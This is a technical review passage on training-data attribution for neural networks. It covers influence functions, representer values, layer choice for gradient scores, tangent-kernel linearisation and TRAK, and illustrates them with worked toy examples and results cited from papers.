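Doubling a and halving b leaves every prediction of the two-parameter network unchanged, but it changes the quantities that many attribution methods use to compute their scores. The feature similarity of two inputs x and x′ is b²xx′, which falls from 1.6 to 0.4 at x = x′ = 1. The dot product of the output's parameter gradients is (a² + b²)xx′, which rises from 3.2 to 6.8 at the same inputs. With only one feature, all the scores change by the same factor, so their ranking stays the same. In a wider network, each hidden unit can be rescaled by a different factor, so the ranking can change. The effect of deleting an example and retraining from scratch does not depend on how the old weights were scaled, so a score that depends on their scaling cannot be right for every set of weights that computes the same function.

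*Same Function, Different Gradients* (Kim, 2026) tested this on transformers, whose attention heads allow the same kind of rescaling. Kim multiplied one of a head's weight matrices by a factor and divided its partner by the same factor, which left the predictions unchanged. In 66 tests on language classifiers, the three heads with the largest gradients before rescaling and the three with the largest gradients afterward typically had only one head in common. Kim also tested gradient clipping, a step in private training that shrinks any example's gradient if it is above a threshold, but did not test attribution scores. In the median test, rescaling changed whether an example's gradient was clipped for 20.8 percent of the examples.

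This obstacle does not affect a method if its scores stay the same under rescaling, or if training fixes the scale. Weight decay fixes the scale in the two-parameter network because the penalty forces a and b to have equal magnitude. Real networks seem to come fairly close to this balance, since eight public models needed factors of only 0.837 to 1.077 to balance their paired matrices. Mild rescalings still changed some rankings in Kim's tests, but balancing the matrices before computing the gradients removed the disagreement in every test.

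Without weight decay, every pair with ab = 1.8 fits the two training points equally well, so the minima form a curve. Because the loss is flat along that curve, the Hessian has no inverse. Damping makes the Hessian invertible, but the result again depends on how the weights are scaled.

### The order of training

If the loss is strongly convex and training runs to convergence, the order of the examples does not affect the final model. But training for large language models often uses each example once and stops well before convergence. *Capturing the Temporal Dependence of Training Data Influence* (Wang, Song and colleagues, 2024) points out that influence functions give two identical examples the same score even if one came at the start of training and the other at the end. The paper instead measures the effect of deleting an example only from the step that used it, with every later batch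 unchanged. In a language model with 410 million parameters, the estimated effect was high for a very short period at the start, low for a long stretch, and then gradually rose again. A separate experiment also suggests that the early period is important, since selecting better data during less than the first 4 percent of training gave about half the improvement of selecting it throughout.

An example's effect can change sign as features form. In *Influence Dynamics and Stagewise Data Attribution*, Lee, Smith and colleagues (2025) trained a two-layer linear network to list the properties of eight objects, including a dog, a cat and a sparrow. The network learned to separate animals from plants first, then mammals from birds, and then finer distinctions. The dog example helped the network learn about the sparrow in the first stage, when the network had to group the two together, and hurt in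 the second, when it had to tell them apart. Retraining without the dog showed the same pattern. When Lee and colleagues removed the dog only for short periods, its absence harmed learning about the cat most around step 3,000 and helped most around step 6,000. Normal training used all eight objects at every step, so these effects changed because the network's features had changed, not because of batch order.

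A method that looks only at the final model must assume that the model doesn't depend on the path training took to reach it. Without that assumption, a method has to follow a particular training run, and its attributions are specific to that run's order of examples.

### Interaction between examples

Adding up individual scores for a group assumes that each example has the same effect regardless of which others are present. *Interaction-Aware Influence Functions for Group Attribution* (Heo, Yun and colleagues, 2026) avoids this assumption. It keeps the usual influence estimate of how far the parameters move but adds the curvature of the output or test loss, which gives a term for every pair of deleted examples. Similar examples tend to be redundant if they have the same label and to complement each other if they have different labels.

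Heo and colleagues tested this on six combinations of data and model, from logistic regression to the image network ResNet-9, by deleting groups of similar examples. The pairwise term improved the rank correlation with retraining in every case, by up to 0.67. Redundancy also matters when choosing data. The researchers selected 5 percent of about 270,000 instruction examples to fine-tune the language model Llama-3.1-8B. On grade-school mathematics problems, the model scored 19 percent when trained on the examples with the highest individual influence, 47 percent with a random selection, and 53 percent when the selection included the pairwise term.

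For the vanishing feature, the pairwise correction is accurate when two of the three copies are deleted but not when all three are. For two copies, the first-order estimate is −1.56, the corrected estimate is −0.65, and the true effect is −0.67. For all three, the corrected estimate is −0.29, while the true effect is still −0.67. The pairwise term is calculated as if the parameters moved by the sum of the single-example shifts. For three copies, that sum moves both weights past zero to −0.61, where their product is positive again, whereas retraining stops at zero.

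## Treating the learned features as fixed

The way to attribute a deep network's output that takes the least computation is to ignore each example's influence through the features, treating the final features as if they had existed before training and applying the linear results to the readout. One result remains exact under this simplification. Yeh, Kim and colleagues (2018), in *Representer Point Selection for Explaining Deep Neural Networks*, proved that if training penalises the squared size of the readout weights, a network's output is a sum with one term per training example, however many layers compute the features.

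### The representer theorem

Let ℓ_i be the loss on training example i, and ℓ_i′ its derivative with respect to the network's output on that example. For squared error, −ℓ_i′ is the residual. Training minimises Σ ℓ_i + ½λ|w|² over the readout weights w and all the weights that produce the features. Suppose it ends at a stationary point, which is any point where the gradient is zero. Then

f(x) = Σ v_i, with v_i = −(ℓ_i′ / λ)(h_i · h(x))

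The term v_i is the representer value of example i for the input x. The proof is the one for the dual form of ridge regression, with learned features in place of fixed ones. At a stationary point the readout's gradient, Σ ℓ_i′ h_i + λw, is zero. Solving for w and taking the dot product with h(x) gives the sum. (Yeh and colleagues average the loss over n examples and don't halve the penalty, so they divide by 2λn instead of λ.)

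A classifier has one output per class, so each training example has one representer value per class. The two-parameter network has a single output, so each example has one value. In that network, b² = 1.6, the penalty strength is 1, and the residuals are 1.4 and −0.2. At x = 1, point 1 has a representer value of 1.4 × 1.6 × 1 = 2.24 and point 2 has −0.2 × 1.6 × 2 = −0.64. These values add up to the network's output of 1.6.

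The theorem assumes a penalty on the readout alone. Joint training of the two-parameter network would then never converge, because shrinking a and enlarging b can lower the penalty indefinitely without changing the predictions. The only stationary point has both weights at zero. The same problem arises in any network that can rescale its features freely. Ordinary weight decay avoids it by penalising every layer, and the result still holds because the proof requires only that the readout's gradient be zero.

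### What the exact sum leaves out

The identity also holds for random features that never changed during training, because the proof doesn't use the gradient of the feature weights. Two networks with the same final features, readout and residuals have the same representer values, even if one learned its features from these examples and the other from different data. The values therefore can't show which examples influenced the features.

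They also don't leave a remainder that we could assign to feature learning. In the two-parameter network, the gradient with respect to b is also zero, which gives b = Σ r_i a x_i, so the output is also Σ r_i a² x_i x. Because a² is also 1.6, the terms are again 2.24 and −0.64. Each calculation accounts for the entire output, so we can't treat one as the readout's share and the other as the features' share.

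Comparing the values with the effects of deletion shows how much this matters.

| Example | Representer value at x = 1 | Change in output after deletion and retraining |
|---|---|---|
| Point 1 of the two-point data | +2.24 | −0.35 |
| Point 2 of the two-point data | −0.64 | +0.40 |
| One of three copies of (1, 3), penalty 7 | +0.22 | −0.67 |

The values have the right signs, since deleting an example with a positive value lowers the output, but their sizes are wrong. Point 1's value is 3.5 times point 2's, yet deleting point 2 changes the output more. With the three copies, each copy's value is a third of the output, but deleting any one of them removes the feature and therefore the whole output.

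### Refitting the readout of a trained model

Many networks don't meet the theorem's condition, either because they were trained without a penalty or because training stopped early. Retraining with a penalty might produce a different network, and the values would then explain the wrong model. Yeh and colleagues instead keep the features fixed, start from the trained readout, and refit it with a squared penalty to match the original network's outputs rather than the labels. For a classifier, the refit minimises the cross-entropy between the old and new class probabilities, which is a convex problem. A weaker penalty keeps the new outputs closer to the old ones but may take longer to converge.

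"Representer Point Selection for Explaining Deep Neural Networks" tests the procedure on a VGG-16 network trained on CIFAR-10, with a penalty of 0.001. It sums the representer values for each image, converts the sums to probabilities, and compares these with the network's output. The correlation was almost 1 on both training and test images, and the whole procedure took less than a minute. This confirms that the sum reproduces the output, but most of the probabilities were close to 0 or 1, so agreement on the class was nearly enough to produce a high correlation. The test also did not involve deleting any training examples.

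The refit also changes what the values mean. Each residual now measures how far the penalty pulls the new readout away from the old one, so a label affects the values only to the extent that the network learned it. The two-parameter network needs no refit, but we can apply one to see the effect. With squared error and a very weak penalty, fitting the readout a to the outputs of 1.6 and 3.2 gives values of 0.32 for point 1 and 1.28 for point 2. They still add up to 1.6, but point 2's value is now positive and the larger of the two. Deleting point 2 raises the output, so values that add up exactly can still have the wrong sign for the effect of removing a point.

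The values take very little compute. On CIFAR-10, the refit took about 7 seconds and the values for one test image then took 0.1 seconds, compared with 267 seconds for influence functions. The values can also reveal faults in a dataset. Yeh and colleagues fine-tuned a network on photographs of animals, and it misclassified 15 of 181 test antelopes, 12 of them as deer. For all 12, the same four training images were among those with the most negative values for the antelope class. These images contained antelopes but were labeled as another animal in the picture, such as a zebra or an elephant.

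"Representer Point Selection for Explaining Deep Neural Networks" reports only one quantitative test of usefulness, which was label cleaning. In a set of car and horse images, 40 percent of the labels were flipped, which reduced test accuracy to 0.55. A simulated user then checked examples in order of score and corrected the wrong labels. Ordering by representer score found as many wrong labels as ordering by influence, and gave higher accuracy after retraining. Both did better than a random order. However, the model was a logistic regression, which learns no features, so the test can't show whether representer values work when features and readout train together. The score was also just the size of ℓ_i′/λ, without the similarity term, so the user was in effect checking the examples that the model fitted worst first.

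### Unstable and repetitive rankings

The same four images came up for all 12 antelopes, which may be significant. Sui, Wu and Sanner found in *Representer Point Selection via Local Jacobian Expansion for Post-hoc Classifier Explanation* (2021) that rankings by representer value are often almost identical for all test inputs in the same predicted class. For a ResNet on CIFAR-10, four test images of the same class had the same top three training images in the same order.

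This happens because test images of one class have similar features, so the loss derivative largely determines the ranking. Suppose training image A has a weight −ℓ′/λ of 0.5 and image B has a weight of 0.1. For a test image with a similarity of 9 to A and 10 to B, their values are 4.5 and 1.0. For another with a similarity of 10 to A and 9 to B, the values are 5.0 and 0.9. Image A ranks first for both, even though the first test image is more similar to B. Such a ranking may still reveal a fault that affects a whole class, but it doesn't explain an error on a particular image.

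Sui and colleagues also found that the explanation depends on the strength of the penalty in the refit. For one test image, penalties of 0.00001, 0.0001, 0.01 and 0.1 produced three different top training images. The original network had no such penalty, so there is no correct strength to choose, and it is unclear whether an explanation applies to the original network or to the refitted one.

Their alternative, local Jacobian expansion, does without the penalty. It assumes that the gradient of the readout w is already close to zero. One takes a small step uphill in the loss to nearby weights w*, then computes each example's gradient g_i with respect to the readout and the Hessian H of the total loss, both at w*. A Newton step leads back to the trained readout:

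w ≈ w* − H⁻¹ Σ g_i

Dividing w* equally among the n examples and taking the dot product with h(x) splits the output into contributions of

(w* · h(x)) / n − h(x) · H⁻¹g_i

The part before the minus sign is the same for every example, so it doesn't affect the ranking. The rest is the influence function of a readout on frozen features, evaluated at w* instead of w.

We can try this on the two-parameter network without a penalty, where any pair with ab = 1.8 fits the data best. Lowering a until ab = 1.7 gives residuals of 1.3 and −0.4. At x = 1, point 1 contributes 0.85 + 0.26 = 1.11 and point 2 contributes 0.85 − 0.16 = 0.69, which add up to 1.8. These contributions are the same for any b, because the inverse Hessian cancels the scale of the features. Ordinary representer values don't have this cancellation, so they depend on that scale even when nothing in training fixes it.

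On CIFAR-10, local Jacobian expansion gave different test images different explanations, and the top three training images stayed the same as the size of the uphill step varied 20-fold. The explanations were also close to those from influence functions, as the formula would suggest. In label-cleaning tests with 20 to 30 percent of the labels flipped, the method did only slightly better than representer values. After 40 percent of the training data had been checked, it had found about 60 more wrong labels in the images (3 percent more) and about 35 more in a set of film reviews. Unlike the earlier logistic regression, these networks learned features. But the method still holds those features fixed, and a score that finds wrong labels may not predict how deleting an example will change a given output.

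### Which layer to use

Other methods compare the gradients of training and test examples with respect to the network's weights, often using only the last layer to save computation. The last-layer gradient is ℓ_i′h_i, so comparing two such gradients again gives a feature similarity multiplied by loss derivatives. The gradient for an earlier layer passes back through the later layers, so it also reflects how an example would change the features. The choice of layer therefore affects how much of the feature route a score can capture.

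Yeh, Taly and colleagues (2022) argue in *First is Better Than Last for Language Data Influence* that last-layer scores are poor because of a cancellation effect. If nearly all examples use a weight, their gradients may be large but push it in opposite directions, so every example gets a large score from a weight that hardly moves. Yeh and colleagues measure this with a cancellation ratio, which divides the total length of the separate pushes from all examples by the distance the weights moved.

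The experiment used a small convolutional network trained on AG News, a set of news stories in four categories. The scores came from TracIn, which takes the dot product of the training and test gradients at each saved checkpoint and adds up the results. For each test story, the network was retrained without the examples that most supported the correct class, or without those that most opposed it. The table gives the average change in the network's prediction for the correct class. If the scores are good, removing supporting examples should lower that prediction (middle column) and removing opposing examples should raise it (right-hand column).

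| Layer used for the scores | Cancellation ratio | Supporting examples deleted | Opposing examples deleted |
|---|---|---|---|
| First (word embeddings) | 1,863 | −0.077 | +0.045 |
| Second | 2,019 | −0.075 | +0.022 |
| Third | 3,126 | +0.012 | +0.006 |
| Last | 2,966 | −0.016 | −0.032 |
| All | 2,368 | −0.065 | +0.046 |

Scores from the word-embedding layer, which stores a list of numbers for each word, were about as good as scores from all the layers together. Scores from the last layer identified opposing training examples so poorly that deleting the supposed opposing examples lowered the prediction for the correct class instead of raising it.

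The gap was larger for BERT models. Yeh and colleagues fine-tuned a small BERT on 50,000 online comments to detect toxic ones, deleted 10 to 100 training comments for each of 40 test comments, and averaged the results over ten retrainings. Deleting supporting comments lowered the prediction by 0.100 when they were chosen by embedding-layer scores, 0.013 with last-layer TracIn, and 0.008 with representer values. On AG News, the drops were 0.166, 0.021 and 0.016. With the larger RoBERTa model, the embedding scores again produced the largest drop on toxic comments, but the differences between methods were no larger than the variation between retrainings.

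These results show that last-layer scores predict the effect of deletion badly, but they don't show that cancellation is the cause. Another explanation is that the similarity term carries too little information, the same problem that made the rankings of images so repetitive. In the toxicity task, one training comment was among the 20 most supporting or 20 most opposing for 39 of the 40 test comments. When Yeh and colleagues kept the loss derivatives but replaced feature similarity with a simple measure of word overlap, deleting supporting comments changed the prediction by −0.067, five times as much as before. This suggests that the similarity term was the problem, at least for this task. Word overlap was no better than the last layer on a task of judging whether one sentence implies another, where a single "not" can reverse the answer.

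Embedding scores depend on word overlap, because a word's embedding has a nonzero gradient only if the word occurs in the text. Two texts with no words in common would score zero if not for the special markers at the start and end of every text, which allow some comparison. When only the comments with the least word overlap could be deleted, no method found examples whose deletion changed the prediction in the expected direction, unless the embeddings stayed frozen during training.

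### The case for middle layers

Vitel and Chhabra dispute the cancellation argument with a counterexample. Suppose a mislabelled and a clean training example have gradients of 2 and −1 for one weight, and 5 and −5 for another. The gradients for the second weight cancel completely. If a validation example has a gradient of 1 for both weights, the scores from the first weight alone are 2 and −1, a gap of 3. With both weights, the scores are 7 and −6, a gap of 13, so including the second weight makes the mislabelled example easier to detect. But if the validation gradient for the second weight were −0.3, including it would make both scores 0.5 and remove the gap.

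So a high cancellation ratio doesn't show whether a weight is useful. In the earlier averaging model, the three gradients at the minimum are 2, 2 and −4. They cancel completely, yet the influence estimates have the right signs and ranking. The gradients also cancel completely in any other model that has converged without a penalty.

To compare layers directly, Vitel and Chhabra fine-tuned RoBERTa-Large, Llama-3.2 1B, Qwen-2.5 1.5B and Mistral 7B on eight tasks from GLUE, a standard set of language-understanding tests. They used up to 4,500 training examples per task and flipped 20 percent of the labels. They computed separate scores from the word embeddings, each of four equal groups of attention layers, and the classification head. For each set of scores, they averaged over the validation examples, discarded the 30 percent of training examples with the lowest averages, and retrained, repeating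 the whole experiment with ten random seeds. The cancellation ratio had little or no correlation with accuracy after retraining, between −0.3 and 0.3 depending on the model and layer.

On Mistral, the early and middle attention layers worked best. They beat the worst layer, usually the head, by 10 to 15 percent in accuracy on most tasks, but their margin over the embeddings was much smaller. With TracIn, the first group of attention layers won 61 percent of its comparisons with other layers, the embeddings 50 percent and the head 20 percent. The pattern varied between models. On RoBERTa, TracIn worked best on the embeddings, while a method called DataInf worked best on the last group of attention layers. On Llama, deleting examples by any layer's averaged scores did no better than deleting them at random.

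How the scores are combined may matter more than the choice of layer. Vitel and Chhabra also tried a voting rule, in which each correctly classified validation example votes for the training examples it ranks lowest, so a few very large scores can't dominate the total. Averaging their Mistral results for TracIn over the eight tasks gives the following accuracies.

| Layer used for the scores | Accuracy with averaged scores (%) | Accuracy with voting (%) |
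|---|---|---|
| Word embeddings | 74.2 | 77.6 |
| Attention layers 0–7 | 75.2 | 78.6 |
| Attention layers 8–15 | 73.3 | 78.2 |
| Attention layers 16–23 | 70.8 | 77.7 |
| Attention layers 24–31 | 70.2 | 77.7 |
| Classification head | 70.2 | 77.7 |

Deleting 30 percent of the examples at random gave 73.6 percent, so averaged scores from the later layers were worse than chance. With voting, every layer beat random deletion, and the gap between the best and worst layers shrank from 5 points to 1. The last layer evidently contains information about which labels are wrong, but a few large scores can obscure it when scores are averaged.

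This weakens the general claim that the first layer is best, but it doesn't contradict the earlier deletion results. Vitel and Chhabra kept the word embeddings frozen during training and used their gradients only to compute the scores, so no example could affect the model by changing them. They also measured overall accuracy after removing a large share of the data, whereas Yeh and colleagues measured single predictions after removing a few examples. Using middle layers with voting is a reasonable way to clean a dataset. For tracing one prediction, the evidence against relying on the last layer alone is stronger than the evidence for any particular replacement.

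### When the features really are fixed

These criticisms of last-layer methods don't apply when training changes only the last layer, as is common when a new classification head is trained on a frozen pretrained network. Yeh and colleagues note that their findings may not hold in that case. The head's training examples cannot affect the outputs through the features, so retraining without one of them means refitting only the head. For squared-error loss, the leverage formula gives the exact effect of removing an example, and for logistic regression, the rescaled influence function gives a close estimate.

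Representer values are a useful intermediate step here. Suppose b² = 1.6 in the two-parameter network came from earlier training on other data, and only a is fitted to the two points. The Hessian for a is 1.6 × 5 + 1 = 9. Dividing the representer values of 2.24 and −0.64 by 9 gives influences of 0.249 and −0.071. The leverages are 1.6/9 = 0.178 and 6.4/9 = 0.711, so the removal effects are −0.249/0.822 = −0.303 and 0.071/0.289 = +0.246. These exactly match the earlier results of refitting a.

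Whether the features count as fixed depends on the question as well as the training procedure. If a company receives a request to delete a photograph and responds by refitting only the head, these formulas correctly predict how the network's outputs will change. But if the photograph was also in the pretraining data, they don't predict the outputs of a network trained without the photograph at any stage.

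## Linearising the whole network: the tangent kernel

Freezing the features leaves out a training example's effect on them. A less drastic approximation lets every parameter change but treats the output as a linear function of the parameters. The results for linear models then apply again, with the output's gradient with respect to the parameters in place of the features.

### Gradients as features

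Let θ be the list of all the network's parameters and g(x) the gradient of the output f(x) with respect to them. For parameters close to a reference point θ₀, the output is approximately

f(x; θ₀) + g(x) · (θ − θ₀)

This expression is the linearised network. Like a readout on fixed features, it is linear in the parameters but not in the input, and it has one feature per parameter. The similarity of two inputs is now the tangent kernel, K(x, x′) = g(x) · g(x′). It is large if a small parameter change that raises the output at x also raises it at x′. The part of g(x) that corresponds to the readout weights is h(x), so the tangent kernel equals the ordinary feature similarity plus a term for each earlier layer.

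In the two-parameter network f(x) = abx, the gradient is (bx, ax) and the tangent kernel is (a² + b²)xx′, or 3.2xx′ at the trained weights. Linearising there gives a Hessian with 9s on the diagonal and 8s off it, known as a Gauss-Newton matrix. The true Hessian has 7s off the diagonal because it includes the curvature of the product ab, which linearisation omits. Both training gradients point in the direction (1, 1), which the Gauss-Newton matrix multiplies by 9 + 8 = 17. Point 1 therefore has an influence of 1.4 × 3.2/17 = 0.264 and a leverage of 3.2/17 = 0.188, and the leverage formula gives a removal effect of −0.264/0.812 = −0.325.

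| Change in output at x = 1 | Delete point 1 | Delete point 2 | Delete one of three copies of (1, 3), penalty 7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retrain the whole network | −0.35 | +0.40 | −0.67 |
| Linearised network | −0.325 | +0.305 | −0.32 |
| Refit the readout only | −0.303 | +0.246 | −0.19 |

The linearised network is closer to the truth than the frozen-feature refit in all three cases, but it predicts only about half of the drop for the vanishing feature. It can't reproduce the collapse because its features are fixed at their trained values.

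### A sum that comes to a multiple of the output

The gradients also give contributions. At a stationary point with a penalty on every parameter, λθ = −Σ ℓ_i′ g(x_i). Taking the dot product with g(x) gives

Σ (−ℓ_i′ / λ) K(x_i, x) = θ · g(x)

For a readout on fixed features, the right-hand side, θ · g(x), equals the output. For a deep network it usually doesn't, but it has a simple value if multiplying all the parameters by a positive number t multiplies the output by t^L. This holds for a network with L layers of weights, no bias terms, and ReLU units (which replace negative values with zero), because each layer contributes one factor of t. Differentiating f(x; tθ) = t^L f(x; θ) with respect to t at t = 1 gives θ · g(x) = L f(x), so the contributions add up to L times the output.

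The two-parameter network has L = 2. At x = 1, point 1 contributes 1.4 × 3.2 = 4.48 and point 2 contributes −0.2 × 6.4 = −1.28, which add up to 3.2, twice the output of 1.6. The sum exceeds the output because the linearised network does not output zero when all its parameters are zero. It outputs f(x) − L f(x), which is −1.6 here, and adding the contributions of 3.2 gives 1.6.

The identity also holds layer by layer. With the other layers fixed, the output is proportional to the weights of any one layer, so the terms from that layer's gradients alone add up to the output. The representer theorem is the last-layer case. The tangent kernel adds these sums over all L layers, which gives L times the output. Dividing by L therefore splits the output exactly, but so does using any single layer, and the identity is no basis for choosing between these splits. In the two-parameter network they happen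 to coincide, because the penalty makes a and b equal in magnitude.

The scaling generally doesn't hold for networks with bias terms, normalisation layers or skip connections, so the identity doesn't cover a standard transformer. The identity also requires training to reach a stationary point. Like other contributions, the ones it gives don't measure the effect of removing a training example.

### One unknown per example

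A linearised network has as many parameters as the original, so its Hessian may be far too large to store. Sun and Valaee avoid it by applying the dual form to the tangent kernel. After any deletion, the retrained parameters of a linearised network differ from the old ones only by a combination of the training gradients. One can therefore write

θ = θ̂ + Σ Δc_i g(x_i)

where θ̂ stands for the parameters trained on all the data, and solve for the coefficients Δc_i. There is one unknown per example, or one per example and class for a classifier, however large the network is.

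Some of the unknowns are known in advance. A deleted example must lose its whole coefficient, which was −ℓ_i′/λ, so only the coefficients of the remaining examples are left to solve for. Deleting more data makes the system smaller. In the two-parameter network with penalty 1, deleting point 1 removes its coefficient of 1.4 and leaves a single unknown, the change Δc in point 2's coefficient. That coefficient must equal point 2's new residual:

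−0.2 + Δc = −0.2 + 6.4 × 1.4 − 12.8 Δc

The solution is Δc = 8.96/13.8 = 0.649. The output at x = 1 therefore changes by −4.48 + 4.155 = −0.325, the same as before.

Sun and Valaee prove that the two formulations have matching, unique solutions if the loss is convex in the model's output, the penalty is positive, and no training gradient is a linear combination of the others. An exact duplicate in the training set violates the last condition. The two-point data also violate it because their gradients are parallel, but the example above still works because only one unknown remains. For squared error, the result is the exact effect of removal in the linearised network, while for other losses it is a Newton step.

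Sun and Valaee linearised a fully connected network and a convolutional one at their random starting parameters, then trained the linearised versions on 2,000 handwritten digits and on 2,000 photographs of aeroplanes and cars. They then deleted between 10 and 90 percent of the data. The dual method was generally faster than the usual influence calculation, and its estimates were about as close to the retrained models. These timings assume that the kernel matrix has already been computed and stored, which may not be practical for a large dataset. For 50,000 images and ten classes, the matrix has 500,000 rows and 500,000 columns and takes up about a terabyte at four bytes per entry.

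The dual form also works for infinitely wide networks, whose tangent kernel sometimes has a closed form. Sun and Valaee removed half the training data for two such networks, and the method accurately estimated the resulting changes at ten test points. This confirms the method for models that are linear in their parameters, but it doesn't show whether an ordinary network behaves like its linearisation.

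### Choosing the kernel

Representer values, tangent-kernel contributions and influence functions all multiply a number that depends on the training example by its similarity to the test input. Tsai, Yeh and Ravikumar (2023), in *Sample based Explanations via Generalized Representers*, prove that a score must have this form if it meets certain conditions. The score must vary continuously with the test input. An example with no effect on its own prediction must have no effect on any other. If one example has no effect on a second, the second must have none on the first. The product of the scores around any cycle of examples must be the same in both directions. A further condition, on the determinants of the score matrix, ensures that the similarity is a valid kernel.

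Methods in this family, which Tsai and colleagues call generalised representers, differ in their kernel and in how they weight each training example. Feature similarity as the kernel gives representer values, and the dot product g(x) · H⁻¹g(x′) gives influence functions. The weight can be the network's own final loss derivative, the derivative from a separate kernel model fitted to the network's outputs, or the sum of the example's loss derivatives, multiplied by the learning rate, over all the training steps that used it. With the trained network's tangent kernel, the sum gave the best results in deletion tests. On CIFAR-10, retraining without examples that opposed a prediction raised that prediction by an average of 3.26 when the weight was the sum, compared with 2.81 for the final derivative and 2.27 for the fitted model. One likely reason is that loss derivatives carry little information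 once the network fits its training data.

None of these properties involves retraining, so the theorem doesn't determine which kernel best predicts removal effects. The family includes scores that measure different things. For ridge regression, it contains both the contributions and the exact single-example removal effects, but only the contributions add up to the output. In the two-parameter network, every kernel is a multiple of xx′, so the choice of kernel doesn't affect the ranking. The choice matters only for networks with more features.

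Tailor, Felicioni and Ciosek (2026), in *A Bayesian Information-Theoretic Approach to Data Attribution*, use the tangent kernel in a method outside this family. They treat the linearised network as a Gaussian process, which gives each prediction a mean and a variance, and score a group of examples by how much removing it raises the uncertainty at the test input. With a noise variance of 1, deleting point 1 of the two-point data raises the uncertainty by 0.10 nats (natural units of information), and deleting point 2 raises it by 0.70. Point 2 has more effect because its larger input helps estimate the slope more precisely. The score accounts for redundancy within a group, but it ignores the labels, so it can't show whether an example raises or lowers the output.

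### TRAK

The best-known attribution method based on the tangent kernel is TRAK, short for "tracing with the randomly-projected after kernel". The after kernel is the tangent kernel computed at the trained parameters. *TRAK* describes the method in five steps.

1. **Linearise.** Take the output to be log(p/(1 − p)), where p is the network's probability for the correct class. The usual classification loss is then log(1 + e^(−output)), as in logistic regression with two classes. Replacing the network with its linearisation turns training into a logistic regression with the gradients g_i as inputs, even if there are a thousand classes.
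2. **Project.** Multiply each gradient by a random matrix to get a much shorter list φ_i of k numbers. With high probability, this approximately preserves the dot products between gradients, up to a common factor.
3. **Correct for curvature.** Stack the projected gradients as the rows of a matrix Φ and score example i for a test input as φ(x) · (ΦᵀΦ)⁻¹φ_i × (1 − p_i), where p_i is the network's probability for the example's correct label. This is an influence function with two simplifications: it gives every example the same curvature and omits the division by 1 minus the leverage.
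4. **Average over models.** Train M networks on random subsets of the data. Average the factor 1 − p_i and the rest of the formula separately over the networks, then multiply the two averages.
5. **Remove small scores.** Move every score towards zero by a fixed amount, and set it to zero if it would change sign. The amount is the one that gives the highest LDS on the trained networks.

The missing leverage correction had little effect in the experiments. With 1,000 projected features and CIFAR-10's 50,000 training images, the average leverage is only 0.02. Averaging over models matters more, because the LDS tests predictions of the mean output over many runs. Using random training subsets also helps with near-duplicates, since some networks are trained on only one of the copies.

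The main comparison was with datamodels, which fit a score for each example directly to the outputs of tens of thousands of retrained networks. On image classifiers and a BERT language model, TRAK reached a similar LDS with, on average, over 100 times less computation. It also beat influence functions and TracIn by a wide margin. On CIFAR-10, its LDS was 0.355 with 100 independently trained networks and 0.329 with 100 checkpoints from five networks. The test averaged five runs per subset, which by Vary and colleagues' estimate would let a perfect method reach about 0.77, so noise in the retrained networks probably isn't the main reason these scores are so far below 1.

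*TRAK* reports two other tests, which deleted the top-ranked examples and then measured how the retrained model changed. In a model that matches images to captions, deleting the 400 top-ranked examples for a pair, less than 0.5 percent of the data, lowered the similarity of the image to its caption by 0.36, compared with 0.11 for deleting the 400 nearest neighbours. The second test traced facts in a small language model back to the texts it learned them from. A text search was much better than TRAK at finding the passages that stated a fact. But deleting the passages TRAK ranked highest and retraining cut the model's accuracy on those facts by 34 percent, compared with 10 percent for the search results and 12 percent for the passages that annotators had marked as stating the facts. Evidently, the examples that cause a model to learn a fact are not always the ones that state it.

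Tong, Zou and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding What TRAK Gets Right and Wrong*, analyse how much error each step of TRAK adds. They prove that the linearisation error can be about as large as the effect of removing an example, so TRAK's scores are unreliable estimates of that effect's size. The scores still separate examples with strong effects from those with weak ones. An example identical to the test input has a much larger effect than an unrelated one, and linearisation preserves that gap. They also find that the leverage correction adds negligible error.

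Projection is riskier because it narrows the gap between the scores of identical and unrelated examples. If the network has d parameters, projecting to k dimensions multiplies the score of an identical example by about k/d, but the scores of unrelated examples by about √(k/d), so the gap narrows as k falls. Tong and colleagues simulated a classifier with 200 parameters and divided the 5th percentile of the identical cases' scores by the 95th percentile of the unrelated cases' scores. A ratio above 1 means the two groups barely overlap.

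| Method | 5th percentile, identical | 95th percentile, unrelated | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retraining | 0.111 | 0.067 | 1.66 |
| Linearised network | 0.180 | 0.121 | 1.49 |
| TRAK, 150 dimensions | 0.135 | 0.096 | 1.42 |
| TRAK, 100 dimensions | 0.081 | 0.073 | 1.11 |
| TRAK, 50 dimensions | 0.042 | 0.047 | 0.89 |
| TRAK, 20 dimensions | 0.012 | 0.029 | 0.42 |

Here linearisation overestimates the effects by more than 60 percent, but in the two-parameter network it underestimated them. No single correction factor would fix both. The main theorems apply only to models with fewer parameters than training examples, which excludes most deep networks. Tong and colleagues saw the same pattern on CIFAR-10, but how many dimensions a large network needs is still unknown.

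### When the features barely move

Linearisation is accurate if the gradients g(x) stay nearly constant as the parameters change. This happens in lazy training, where a network fits its data with tiny changes to its parameters. For example, suppose the two-parameter network without a penalty starts at a = b = 1 and has output α(ab − 1)x, where α is a fixed output scale. The best slope for the two training points is 1.8, so training must raise ab from 1 to 1 + 1.8/α. With α = 1, ab rises to 2.8 and the tangent kernel grows by 180 percent, while with α = 100, ab rises to 1.018 and the kernel grows by 1.8 percent. Both networks end with the same predictions, but only the second is well described by its linearisation at the start.

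Geiger, Spigler and colleagues (2019), in *Disentangling feature and lazy training in deep neural networks*, varied this output scale, α, over 11 orders of magnitude in networks of different widths. The training regime depended on α multiplied by the square root of the width. When this product was large, the kernel barely changed and the test error matched that of a model with the kernel frozen at its initial value. When it was small, the network entered the feature-learning regime, where the kernel moved more as the product shrank. In deep networks, a tenfold reduction in α increased this movement by a factor approaching 100. *The Onset of Variance-Limited Behavior for Networks* (2022) derives that the features themselves move in inverse proportion to the same product, while the output changes by a similar amount in either regime.

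Wider networks are therefore lazier, unless α shrinks to compensate. Laziness also depends on depth. *Neural Tangent Kernel Beyond the Infinite-Width Limit* (2022) reports that the relative change in the kernel goes to zero, even for large initial weights, if the output scale grows exponentially with the number of layers.

Whether a practical network is lazy seems to depend on its architecture. In Geiger and colleagues' tests, fully connected networks usually had a lower test error in the lazy regime, while convolutional networks on CIFAR-10 did better when they learned features. *A Phase Diagram for Deep Learning* (2020) describes the same contrast. An image classifier tuned for accuracy is therefore likely to be in the feature-learning regime, where linearising around the initial parameters fails. Sun and Valaee suggest that linearising may work better for fine-tuning a pretrained model,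 since its parameters often stay close to their starting values.

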